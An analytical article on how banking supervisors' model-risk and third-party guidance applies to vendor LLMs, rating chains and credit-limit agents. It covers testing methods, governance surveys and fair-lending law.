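The 2026 guidance shortens the section on vendor products, dropping the list of what vendors should provide, the advice on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, and the call for a contingency plan. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies concede that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology, but write that the principles "remain applicable". The bank should still understand the product's design, development data and performance, have its own staff or an outside firm validate it, and keep monitoring it.

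The current guidance's section on vendor models covers a purchased credit score or fraud detector but not a vendor's LLM, because footnote 3 excludes generative AI. A bank that wants a procedure for testing a closed LLM will get more help from the 2011 guidance, even though the agencies have withdrawn it.

### How an LLM differs from a purchased score

The 2011 guidance assumes the vendor can explain what its product is for. A vendor of default scores can do this in a sentence, and can test the score on loans before selling it. An LLM vendor sells the same product to banks, schools and game developers. Its test results may cover mathematics and programming, and its list of limitations will be general, so a lender can't learn from either how often the LLM overlooks a debt in a small firm's accounts.

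LLM vendors also rarely disclose their training data in any detail, so a validator can't check whether the data resembles the bank's borrowers and may get misleading test results. Suppose the validator has the LLM grade the 2021 accounts of 100 listed companies, 20 of which later went bankrupt. The LLM may give those 20 bad grades because its training data covered their bankruptcies, which won't help with a new borrower. Removing the names may not be enough, because the LLM might identify the companies from their figures. Accounts that firms prepared after the LLM's release are safer test data, and so are the bank's own files on small private firms.

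In 2011, the agencies also wanted a log of every change to a model's code. A bank can log changes to its own prompts, but it can't log a change that the vendor makes without telling it.

Finally, the bank may reach the LLM through another supplier. For example, the bank's loan software vendor may add a feature that sends borrowers' documents to another company's LLM. The bank has no contract with the LLM's owner and might not know which LLM it is using. Regulators have noticed a similar problem with core providers, the companies that run banks' basic systems. According to *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026), regulators said in September that these firms sometimes give banks little transparency.

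Such chains can also hide a shared dependence. A bank might keep a second supplier's assistant as a fallback and discover during an outage that both assistants run on the same LLM.

### Owner, application and service

Banks discussing an LLM behind an API often mix up three claims: that the vendor owns the model, that the bank's application is the model, and that the API is an IT service. Each is at least partly true, but they concern different questions.

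The vendor owns the model in the developers' sense, but that doesn't mean it manages the bank's risk. The vendor doesn't know that a loan officer is about to lend $500,000 based on a summary. The 2011 position was that "Banks are expected to validate their own use of vendor products", which a vendor can't do for them. McKenzie (2026) similarly argues in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* that banks are becoming accountable for decision-making systems they did not design and can't see into.

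At least for the rating chain, the bank's application is the model in the supervisors' sense, and the vendor's LLM is only a component. Treating the application as the model works less well for the assistant, because the bank has built almost nothing. The bank should instead list its uses of the assistant, such as summarising borrowers' accounts for lending decisions, since these are the nearest thing to an application.

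The technology and security teams also have to review the API as an IT service, because it can fail, needs passwords, and sends customers' data outside the bank. But a service that is available 99.9% of the time can still misread a balance sheet, and the usual IT checks wouldn't detect the error.

### The 2023 guidance on third parties

In the US, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023) covers LLM vendors, although the agencies didn't write it for models. It applies to any business arrangement between a bank and another organisation. An arrangement can count even without a contract or payment, so a department's free trial of a chatbot might qualify.

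The guidance is relevant to banks of every size, but the agencies aim their model risk guidance mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The difference matters because community banks rely on vendors to keep up with AI, and their executives want regulatory standards that account for the added risk (Ni, 2026, *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI*).

The agencies divide a vendor relationship into planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. Before signing with the assistant's vendor, a bank would typically review the vendor's finances, security, insurance, disaster plans and subcontractors. If the vendor won't share something, the bank should record the gap and consider the resulting risk. It can look for other evidence, add controls or choose a different vendor.

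The agencies never ask for a review of conceptual soundness, a sensitivity analysis, back-testing or a challenge by independent modelling experts. The closest they come is telling banks to assess whether the vendor can "perform the activity as expected" and suggesting performance measures for the contract. A bank could read those passages as calling for an accuracy test, but staff who buy software are more likely to write response times into the contract. The assistant could meet all of those targets and still omit a debt from four summaries out of 100.

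| | 2011 model risk guidance | 2026 model risk guidance | 2023 third-party guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers a vendor's LLM? | If the bank's use of it meets the definition | No | Yes |
| Understand the design and development data | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Test the output | Yes, against the bank's own outcomes | Yes, through outcomes analysis | Only through general performance measures |
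| When the vendor withholds information | Rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking | Apply the same principles | Record the gap, then seek other evidence, add controls or change vendor |
| Plan for losing the vendor | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |

In its FAQs, the OCC (2020) told banks to apply both third-party and model risk management to third-party models, and to check both the relationship and "the model itself". It also warned them not to take a vendor's validation report at face value. The 2023 guidance replaced those FAQs. The agencies left some of the answers out because they thought other texts covered the subject, and they confirmed that separate guidance on particular topics would stay in force.

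That arrangement worked while the model risk guidance covered the product. Since April 2026 that guidance has not covered LLMs, so only the third-party guidance still applies. Some commenters asked the agencies in 2021 to address AI, but the agencies preferred to keep the guidance general.

Commenters also objected that banks have no contract with a vendor's subcontractors and little leverage over them. The agencies responded by focusing on how well the vendor oversees its subcontractors, so a bank isn't expected to assess each one. Banks still want to know where their responsibility for these "Nth-party" relationships ends, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026). Relying on the vendor's oversight is a weak safeguard when loan software contains an LLM, because the software company may have no more insight into the LLM than the bank has.

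### The proposed replacement

In September 2026 the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration proposed shorter third-party risk management guidance. The public can comment until December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The proposal would drop the long lists of contract terms and monitoring factors, as Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains, and examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about its risks. The bank would still be liable for its vendors' actions when they perform regulated banking activities.

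One of the proposed changes that matter for LLMs would make a relationship higher-risk if its *disruption* could lead to a serious enough breach of law or material harm to the bank's finances. An LLM that stops working is clearly a disruption, but it is much less clear that the word covers one that keeps working and gives wrong answers.

The agencies would also accept that a bank may not keep extensive inventories of low-risk relationships, such as those for clerical tasks. A bank could regard summarising documents as clerical and leave the assistant off both the vendor list and the model inventory. Nobody would then have a reason to review the assistant when its use changed.

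### Microsoft Copilot

Banks have already had to decide what to do with a product like the assistant. Microsoft Copilot is a general-purpose assistant for office work, and it reached bank employees at record speed. The 2011 guidance was still in force, so a bank that called Copilot a model would have had to validate it before use. Most banks avoided this by classing Copilot and similar tools as productivity tools, the trade publication Risk.net reported in April 2026 and repeated in *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*

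The underlying survey covered only 13 banks. Eleven of them, including Citi and JP Morgan, didn't validate LLMs by default. A summary on Risk.net's *Risk Management* page describes these 11 more mildly, as taking a flexible approach that depends on the level of risk. So "most banks skipped validation" is probably right for Copilot in everyday office use, but it doesn't mean those banks never test an LLM application.

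Supporters of the classification argued on practical grounds that validation was slowing their adoption of generative AI, and that a bank couldn't risk falling behind. They also argued that validation didn't suit the product, since back-testing is reasonable for a default model but hard for a system that seldom gives the same answer twice.

An analogy with spreadsheets is a better argument for their position. A bank validates a pricing formula built in a spreadsheet program, but not the program itself or a list of birthdays kept in it. By the same reasoning, a bank should validate only the important things people do with Copilot, rather than try to validate Copilot in general.

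A bank can find an important spreadsheet because it is a file with a name and an owner, but a prompt that an officer types into a chat window may leave no trace except a paragraph in a credit memo. Classifying a general-purpose assistant as a productivity tool is therefore defensible only if the bank can detect when employees use it for something more serious.

Krishan Kumar Sharma of Citi wants banks to classify such systems formally as models, but told Risk.net that validation can't be as exhaustive for generative AI as for deterministic models. Sharma said banks also need a library of approved prompts and a person who checks the output, and called human review the most important control against hallucination. Sharma bases the recommendation to validate on testing but withheld the results for confidentiality, so outsiders can't judge how much difference validation made.

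Skipping testing also creates a regulatory risk. Supervisors wrote the 2011 guidance after banks had developed their own practices, and experienced model risk managers expect the same to happen with generative AI. A bank that has never tested its assistant could then have years of work to catch up on.

### The assistant in a credit decision

Suppose the lending department gives the assistant to its loan officers in January as a productivity tool. At first, an officer reads the borrower's accounts and uses the assistant's summary to save time on notes. If the summary is wrong, the officer notices and loses a few minutes.

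By April the officer has thirty files a week and has found the summaries reliable. One file is for a furniture maker that earns $500,000 a year. The summary gives its debt as $1.5 million, or three times earnings, which is correct for the bank loans on the balance sheet. But a note on page 19 of the accounts discloses another $750,000 owed to the owner's family, which makes the true ratio 4.5. Bank policy requires any firm with a ratio above 4 to go to a senior officer, but this officer copies "three times earnings" into the credit memo and approves the loan.

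The important change was that the officer stopped opening the accounts, because until then somebody would have caught a wrong figure before the bank lent money on it. A bank can test any general-purpose tool by asking whether anyone would notice a wrong output before the bank acted on it. If nobody would, the tool has become part of the credit decision, regardless of the licence terms.

How often officers read the accounts makes a large difference to the number of errors that get through. Suppose the assistant gets a key figure wrong in 2% of 5,000 files a year, or 100 files, and an officer who reads the accounts catches nine errors in ten. If officers always read the accounts, ten errors remain. If they read them for one file in five, they catch 18 errors and 82 remain. The vendor, the LLM and its error rate are the same in both cases, and both would fit a policy that requires "human review".

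None of the US texts would prompt the bank to act at this point. A ratio calculated from the accounts probably isn't an estimate under the 2011 definition, and the 2026 guidance excludes the assistant. Under the third-party guidance, a bank should reassess the relationship when its risks change, but the vendor and the contract have not changed since January. The UK rules come closest to prompting action, because under them heavier reliance is a reason to raise the assistant's tier.

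The bank's own policy therefore has to supply the trigger. For example, *Control 3.8*, an unofficial template on GitHub, puts Copilot in the lowest of three risk tiers for internal productivity, the middle tier for decisions within a business unit, and the top tier for lending or work that clients see. It also prohibits unsupervised lending decisions. The tiers are sensible, but to apply them the bank has to know what an officer is using Copilot for at any given time.

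Changing the credit memo would be simpler. Requiring a page number from the borrower's accounts for each figure would push officers to open the accounts, although a hurried officer may copy the page number from the assistant too. A program could also fill in the debt and earnings from data that staff have checked. If many officers want the assistant to produce the figures, the bank should build an application with a fixed prompt to do this and validate it as it would the rating chain.

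### Testing without access to the network

The bank can learn a good deal about a closed LLM by testing it on its own tasks. Suppose a validator checks the debt figure in 300 summaries and finds no mistakes. That doesn't prove that the error rate is zero, but if it were 1%, the chance of 300 correct summaries in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The validator can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1% for files like these. With only 30 files, the error rate could still be nearly 10% even if the validator found no errors. The test files have to resemble real ones, including poor scans and debts that appear only in the notes.

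The validator can also do sensitivity analysis without the code. They can double the debt in a file and check that the summary changes to match, or move a note about family debt from page 19 to page 3 and check that the summary stays the same. If the assistant reports the debt when it is on page 3 but misses it on page 19, the bank has found a limitation that the vendor may not know about. For benchmarking, the validator can run the same files through another company's LLM or compare the summaries with an experienced officer's. An officer is the better benchmark, since two LLMs trained on much of the same public text may make the same mistakes.

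These results apply to one version of the LLM. Some vendors let API customers request a fixed, dated version, which developers call pinning. The bank then decides when to move to a newer version, until the vendor retires the old one. Customers of a finished assistant often have less choice. Even if the LLM is pinned, the vendor may change the assistant's hidden instructions or the software that reads uploaded files.

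The bank can watch for such changes by running the same 50 prompts every week. Suppose two answers, or 4%, usually differ in substance from the week before. By chance alone, ten or more would differ only about once in 40,000 weeks. So if ten answers change this week, the vendor has almost certainly changed something, and the bank should repeat its accuracy tests before officers rely on the new answers. The Consumer Bankers Association's report describes a broader shift from validating a product before use to managing its risks in real time. For a product that changes without notice, the bank needs both, because monitoring detects a change but doesn't show whether the system was good enough to start with.

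A bank needs enough notice to retest its applications before a vendor retires a model. Suppose a vendor gives 90 days' notice, about 13 weeks, before retiring an LLM that ten of the bank's applications use. If each application needs a 60-hour review and one validator can spend 30 hours a week on the reviews, the work takes 20 weeks. The bank would need a second validator, a shorter test for the less important applications, or a longer notice period.

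A contract can secure some of this. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies listed many possible terms in 2023, and a bank can adapt several of them to an LLM:

- Notice of significant operational changes can include new versions of the LLM and retirement dates.
- Notice of new subcontractors can include a switch to another company's LLM.
- Limits on the use of the bank's data can stop the vendor from training on borrowers' accounts.
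- Help with an orderly transition can include a period in which the old and new versions both run, so that validators can compare them.

A small bank may not get these terms from a large technology company. The Consumer Bankers Association has pointed to banks' "structural dependence" on a few very large suppliers. The 2023 guidance acknowledges that banks may have limited negotiating power, and suggests that they might negotiate as a group, find another vendor or do the work in-house. For an LLM, doing the work in-house usually means downloading a publicly released model and running it on the bank's own computers. Nobody else can then change or withdraw the model, but its training data will probably still be secret, and the bank has to maintain the system itself.

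A bank that can't get a fixed version, notice of changes or a better product can still limit how it uses the one it has. In 2011 the agencies advised banks to pay more attention to the limitations of any model they can't fully test, tell senior management about them and restrict the model's use. For the assistant, a bank could allow summaries for officers who have the accounts open and prohibit any figure in a credit memo that comes only from the chat window.

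## What happens to systems outside the definition

If a bank prohibits credit memo figures taken only from the assistant's chat window, that is the bank's own rule. Whether a supervisor also expects the bank to test the assistant depends on the country. The table compares the four example systems under the four main texts, assuming a bank that has more than $30 billion in assets, has UK permission to use internal capital models, and lends in Canada after E-23 takes effect in May 2027. The last row adds a regression that grades the same borrowers as the rating chain.

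| System | US, 2011 | US, 2026 | UK | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant (written summaries) | Not a model, but needs rigorous control | Excluded as generative AI | Model | Model |
| The rating chain | Model | Excluded as generative AI | Model | Model |
| The policy search | Not a model, but needs rigorous control | Excluded as generative AI | Model, probably in a low tier | Model, possibly with negligible risk |
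| The limit agent | Arguably a model | Excluded as agentic AI | Model | Model, with a higher rating for autonomy |
| A regression that grades borrowers | Model | Model | Model | Model |

Only the 2026 US guidance separates the rating chain from the regression, although both grade the same firms from 1 to 10.

### How banks govern LLM systems

According to WatersTechnology's *Banks split over AI risk management*, some banks treat AI as a model risk for specialist teams to manage, while others treat it as an enterprise risk for senior leaders to oversee. Model risk teams are mostly in charge for now.

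The choice affects which problems a bank looks for. A model risk team would probably start by checking how often the limit agent sets the wrong credit line. An enterprise risk committee would be more likely to start with the agent's permissions, the customer data it reads and what happens if it fails on a weekend. The limit agent needs both reviews, so the camps disagree mainly about who should coordinate them.

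Deloitte's *Banking on trust* (2026) found a similar split in a survey of 135 senior people at large banks. It sorted the banks into four levels of AI governance. In the top level, 53% treated AI as a "transverse" risk that runs through existing categories such as model, data, cyber and legal risk, compared with 43% in the second-lowest level. The rest in both levels gave AI its own entry in the bank's list of risks.

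Deloitte recommends the transverse approach, but the survey is weak evidence for it. Only 13% of respondents, about 17 people, were in the top level, so a gap of ten percentage points is fewer than two people. The sample also includes 22 people from banks based in Denmark, which doesn't have 22 large banks, so some banks probably appear more than once.

Risk.net's 2026 study of 44 banks found that they were building governance for generative AI in parallel with model risk management. Most had set up AI governance committees, but ownership was fragmented, according to Risk.net's *Model Risk* page.

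When two groups review systems in parallel, each can assume that the other has done the testing. For example, the AI committee might approve the rating chain's vendor, purpose and use of customer data, and expect the validators to check the grades. The validators might see "generative AI" on the form and, following the 2026 definition, leave the chain to the committee. Both groups would then have a record of the chain, but nobody would have compared its grades with those of an experienced credit officer.

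Unclear ownership at the top makes this more likely. In Deloitte's survey, 36% of respondents said executive ownership of AI risk at their bank was unclear or undefined. While 61% reported risk monitoring across the whole life of traditional AI systems and 59% did for generative ones, only 44% did for agents.

A third of the banks in Risk.net's study keep no logs for generative AI, and roughly half keep logs but use them mainly for audits or for investigating past problems, according to WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models*. Only one bank, a specialist European lender, records and reviews every prompt and output of its live systems. So at most of these banks, a loan officer could use the assistant for weekly credit grades without anyone learning of it from the logs.

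WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports that only one in five banks use tools to formally monitor whether human review works. Four of the six global systemically important banks that answered track measures such as how many errors reviewers detect, as do two challenger banks.

A bank can measure how often its reviewers catch errors, with little effort, by planting some. If it puts 50 wrong debt figures into a month's summaries and loan officers flag 20, the review catches 40% of such errors. If the bank had assumed 90%, six times as many errors would be getting through as it expected.

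Listing a system as a model doesn't guarantee that it is well controlled either. Many banks in the Risk.net study don't document what they would do if one of their most important models failed. Bankers also said that lower-risk models get too much review, and that model risk teams have more AI work without more staff.

Banks had been widening their definitions of a model before the US agencies narrowed theirs. *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking*, from Moody's, reports on a survey of 79 model risk leaders that Risk.net carried out with Moody's in January and February 2026. Every bank had more models than two years earlier, and 17% of the investment banks said their number had grown by more than half. Moody's says that new regulation and AI were leading banks to reconsider what counts as a model and to include tools from their compliance and fraud departments.

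Moody's sells software for managing models, so it benefits if banks believe their inventories are growing. Still, Risk.net's own study found that inventories ranged from a few dozen models to between 2,500 and 4,999 at one very large US bank. Bank size explains some of that range, but differences in what banks call a model probably explain some too.

Surveys like these rely on banks to describe themselves, and the answers depend on who responds. None of the 24 heads of AI governance in Deloitte's sample put their own bank in the top level, but 16% of the other 111 executives did. The governance heads also gave lower scores for monitoring, averaging 55 out of 100 compared with 66 for the others. Because they are closest to the work, the true figures are probably somewhat worse than the headline ones.

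### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC published its framework for examiners as Bulletin 2026-54 on November 4, 2026. It groups the framework's sixteen components into six pillars, with two components appearing under two pillars each. The questions in the last column are illustrations and do not come from the OCC.

| Pillar | Components | What an examiner might ask about the limit agent |
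|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May it cut credit lines as well as raise them? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | How much could it lend by mistake in one night? |
| Control | Human controls, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | Does software enforce the $25,000 cap, or does only the prompt mention it? |
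| Oversight | Governance and accountability, human controls, performance monitoring, reporting and transparency | Which manager answers for its decisions? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | Who can switch it off on a Sunday? |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation and auditability, vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge | Who outside the lending department has tested it? |

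The OCC suggests that a bank classify each use of AI by its potential consequences, how much of the decision the bank delegates to it, and the degree of human oversight. The sophistication of the technology matters less. Morrison Foerster lists further factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data is, and how much the system is permitted to do.

Under this approach, the limit agent would rank well above the assistant when an officer uses the assistant to tidy an email, even if both run on the same LLM. The rating chain and the regression that grades borrowers would rank about the same, because a wrong grade does the same harm whichever method produced it. An examiner who followed the framework's logic would therefore treat the chain and the regression more alike than the model risk guidance does.

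The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human control. A person "in the loop" reviews and approves an output before the bank acts on it, and a person "on the loop" actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Loan officers are in the loop for the limit agent's larger changes. A manager who reads a report of the smaller changes the next morning is not really on the loop, because that requires watching the agent while it runs and being able to stop it.

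#### Model risk principles come back in part

One way to manage systems outside the definition is to extend model risk management to them. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, certain model risk principles "may be instructive" for developing, using, validating and monitoring these systems. A bank may adjust the scope, frequency and independence of this work based on how serious the consequences are, how often the system changes, how much its answers vary from run to run, and how much it depends on a vendor.

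An OCC examiner can therefore ask about validation of the rating chain even though the validation guidance excludes it. The examiner could ask how the chain's grades compare with credit officers' grades and how the bank retests the chain after the vendor updates the LLM. Monitoring may cover rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance, so it would not be enough for a bank to report that 93% of grades are right if the wrong grades included those for its largest loans.

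Dependence on a shared LLM gets less attention. The agencies tell banks to consider their models in the aggregate, but the OCC wrote that its framework does not imply "any requirement to aggregate SI risk" (SI, or Super Intelligence, is its term for AI). Morrison Foerster notes that internal reports may cover concentrations, so a bank could still tell its board that ten tools depend on one LLM.

#### A framework without expectations

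Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it. The wording is also permissive. A bank's controls "could" grow stricter as the consequences grow, and a bank "may" keep a complete inventory.

Banks will probably use the examiner guidance. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) notes that banks typically comply closely with such documents, even though they don't bind like a rule. A bank that knows what an examiner may ask has an obvious reason to prepare answers. If those answers are poor, the examiner still has to meet the stricter 2026 standard before issuing a formal criticism.

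The framework also reaches only the banks that the OCC supervises, so two large American banks with identical rating chains could face different questions.

### State examiners, credit unions and Congress

In September, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella group for state supervisors, published questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers that state examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

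That figure counts banks, not assets, and most state-supervised banks are too small for the 2026 guidance to matter much, even for the regression. A $2 billion state bank could therefore face its first detailed questions about any credit system because of the playbook, and the examiner could ask them regardless of the type of algorithm.

Small banks can also get help from the Treasury. In February, it issued the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework along with its lexicon, and it plans four more resources, according to *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026). A small bank with no validators to write its controls could start from the framework.

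Credit unions face a wider gap. Their federal supervisor, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), was not among the agencies that issued the 2026 guidance. In its May 2025 report on AI in finance, the GAO found that the NCUA's model risk guidance was limited in scope and detail, and recommended that the NCUA extend it to more kinds of models, including AI.

The GAO also found that the NCUA lacked the authority to examine the technology companies that serve credit unions. The federal banking agencies can examine many of the companies that serve banks. Since 2015, the GAO has asked Congress to consider giving the NCUA this power. This gap matters for LLMs because a credit union is much more likely to buy loan software with an LLM inside it than to build its own rating chain. If the LLM misreads accounts at 300 credit unions, the NCUA can ask each credit union about it but can't inspect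 the company that sold the software.

The state attorneys general who appealed to Congress over agentic AI were asking for something stronger than either examiner document, because a statute could create duties that courts can enforce.

### Laws that apply whatever the label

Some duties of that kind already exist. The OCC told its examiners that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations but can make it harder to see how a requirement applies or to explain a result.

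The most important law for the lending department is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B implements. It prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, religion, national origin and age, and it covers loans to businesses as well as to people. It applies whether the lender used a model, a spreadsheet or an officer's judgment.

An LLM creates a particular difficulty here because a regression uses only the variables its developers chose, while the rating chain processes whole documents, which may include the owner's name or a mention of maternity leave. A validator could take 200 files, change only the owner's first name from a man's to a woman's, and run the chain on both versions. If 14 firms got a worse grade with the woman's name and four got a better one, the validator should investigate, because chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided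 only about 3% of the time.

The federal government has narrowed its position on disparate impact, a way to prove lending discrimination by showing that a neutral practice harms one group much more than others without a good business reason. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. That July, the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the theory from Regulation B, so lenders should check the regulation's current wording. None of these steps legalised treating an applicant worse because of sex or race.

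States can still act under their own laws. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations over claims that, among other things, it failed to test its AI underwriting for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest is not a bank, and the claims did not depend on whether its system was a "model" under any banking guidance.

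#### Explaining a refusal

Regulation B also requires a lender to explain adverse action, such as refusing a loan. The reasons must be specific and describe what the lender actually considered, so telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. A business with revenue of $1 million or less gets much the same notice as a consumer, normally within 30 days. The lender must notify a larger business within a reasonable time and give it written reasons on request.

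With a regression, a bank can calculate which variable lowered the score most. With the rating chain, it can ask the LLM why it gave a firm a 7, but the LLM may produce a plausible reason that had no effect on the grade. Suppose the LLM's answer cites the firm's short trading history. The bank can test this by changing the history from two years to ten and rerunning the file. If the grade stays at 7, but falls to 5 when the bank halves the firm's debt, then the debt was the real reason and the first explanation would have misled the borrower.

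This is close to the sensitivity analysis that the agencies recommended in 2011 for vendors' models. To give accurate reasons, a bank has to do some of the testing that the 2026 guidance no longer covers, at least for the applicants it turns down. The law doesn't require the bank to check whether the grade was right, so the bank can accurately explain a refusal that was a bad decision.

The limit agent raises the same problem even when no customer has applied for credit. Regulation B generally treats an unfavourable change to one customer's account as adverse action, unless the customer was inactive or behind on payments. If the agent cuts 400 credit lines in a night, the bank may have to explain the cuts to 400 customers. Those explanations require a record of what the agent considered in each case, which a bank without logs doesn't have.

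#### An older definition in the same regulation

Regulation B has its own test for credit scoring systems, written long before LLMs. A lender may use an applicant's age as a predictive factor only in a system that is "empirically derived" and "demonstrably and statistically sound". The system's developers must have compared creditworthy with uncreditworthy applicants, and the lender must validate it with accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically.

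The bank's default regression could pass this test. The rating chain would not, because nobody fitted it to the bank's past applicants, so the regulation would put it in the same category as a loan officer's judgment. When grading sole traders, the bank would have to leave age out or use it only in the narrow ways the law allows a loan officer. Unlike the model risk guidance, the regulation gives the bank less freedom with an untested method than with a tested one.

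### Where the gaps are

These laws protect borrowers from some kinds of unfair treatment, but they rarely require a bank to find out whether its system works. In the United States, an excluded system can miss out on four things that a listed model normally gets.

**An inventory entry.** Without one, nobody schedules a test. It is hard to say how common this is. Deloitte's headline is that 72% of banks have registered less than half of their AI uses. If that were so, the average share registered could be at most

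0.72 × 50% + 0.28 × 100% = 64%

But Deloitte also gives averages of 68% for systemically important banks and 73% for other large banks. Either the figures cover different groups of respondents or one of them is wrong, so neither is a safe basis for a policy.

Developers usually test their own systems, but they also adjust a system until it passes. If they reword the rating chain's prompts until it grades 190 of 200 files correctly (95%), an independent validator using 200 new files might find that it grades only 172 correctly (86%), because some of the rewording suited only the developers' files. The guidance expects this check for a regression at a bank above the $30 billion threshold. For the chain, an OCC examiner may ask about it, and the bank may reply that it judged the developers' test to be enough.

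When the limit agent overlooked the printing firm's equipment loan, each department's part of the pipeline had worked, so no department is responsible for the mistake unless the bank names an owner for the whole pipeline. The OCC suggests assigning an owner to each use of AI, which would solve this problem if banks did it.

Suppose the bank in the table uses the same rating chain in New York and London. If London's validators find that the chain misgrades firms with poorly scanned documents, the US guidance doesn't call for the New York office to act on the finding, even though both offices use the same prompts and LLM.

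The sensible response is to share the validation report and fix the chain everywhere. Large banks may find it cheaper to apply the strictest standard to shared systems than to keep two sets of records. A bank that operates only in the United States has no such incentive. Most banks in the Risk.net study expect the difference to grow as supervision of model risk eases in the United States and tightens in Europe. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board published twelve sound practices for adopting AI, according to Deloitte, but it can't compel national supervisors to follow them.

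### The case for flexibility

These gaps are arguably worth accepting for now. The 2011 guidance was meant as a set of principles, but over fifteen years it turned into validation cycles, documentation standards and organisation charts. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) recounts that the industry complained, and the OCC came to agree, that supervisors were applying the guidance more prescriptively than intended, especially at community banks. Detailed rules for LLMs written in 2026 could become rigid in the same way, and banks will have replaced the technology they cover by 2028.

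Delay also has a cost, which validation policies rarely include. *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (Law360, 2026) reports that the OCC said in May that banks can use AI to defend against attacks and support risk management. Suppose an LLM tool that reads payment instructions would prevent $200,000 of fraud a month, and that a full validation takes six months while a short test takes one. The extra five months would cost the bank $1 million in fraud, which is worthwhile only if the longer review is likely to find a flaw that would cost more. The longer review probably isn't worthwhile for a tool that only raises alerts for staff to investigate.

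Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve made a related argument in a July speech, that low-risk uses of AI should get lighter regulation, according to *Bowman*, American Banker's report of the speech (Campbell, 2026). Few people would dispute that for a meeting summary, but the exclusion in the 2026 guidance also covers the $10 million loan grade, so it is a poor way to carry out her idea. Tiering by consequence, as the OCC's framework suggests, fits it much better.

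Flexibility in testing works best when the bank bears the losses from its mistakes. If the rating chain grades weak firms too generously, the bank loses money and has a strong reason to find out why. If the chain wrongly refuses a sound furniture maker, the bank loses perhaps $9,000 of interest and never learns of the mistake, because it can't see whether a firm it refused would have repaid. The furniture maker may lose a contract worth far more. A bank left to choose its own tests will tend to look for overly generous ratings and not for wrongful refusals.

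The other weak point is how much banks do voluntarily. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that the technology may be moving too fast for definitive guidance but argues that banks must still face the risks. The missing logs suggest that many are not yet doing so. The Risk.net study also covers banks outside the United States, however, so this evidence doesn't show that the American exclusion is to blame. Supervisors' expectations don't seem to produce good records by themselves either.

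Deloitte argues that good governance speeds up adoption. In its survey, banks at the highest level of governance had fully implemented AI in an average of 5.5 of ten business areas, compared with 0.7 for banks at the lowest. But banks that use AI widely have more reason to build governance, so wide use may lead to better governance instead. Weekly use by employees was 71% in both groups, which suggests that staff use AI even where governance is weak, perhaps without the bank knowing.

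The law firm Davis Polk expects the agencies to set out principles for AI in future guidance. A bank that starts logging the rating chain's inputs, prompts and grades now will have a year of defaults to compare them with by the end of 2027, whatever that guidance requires. A bank that waits can still write the policy later, but it will have no record of the earlier grades.
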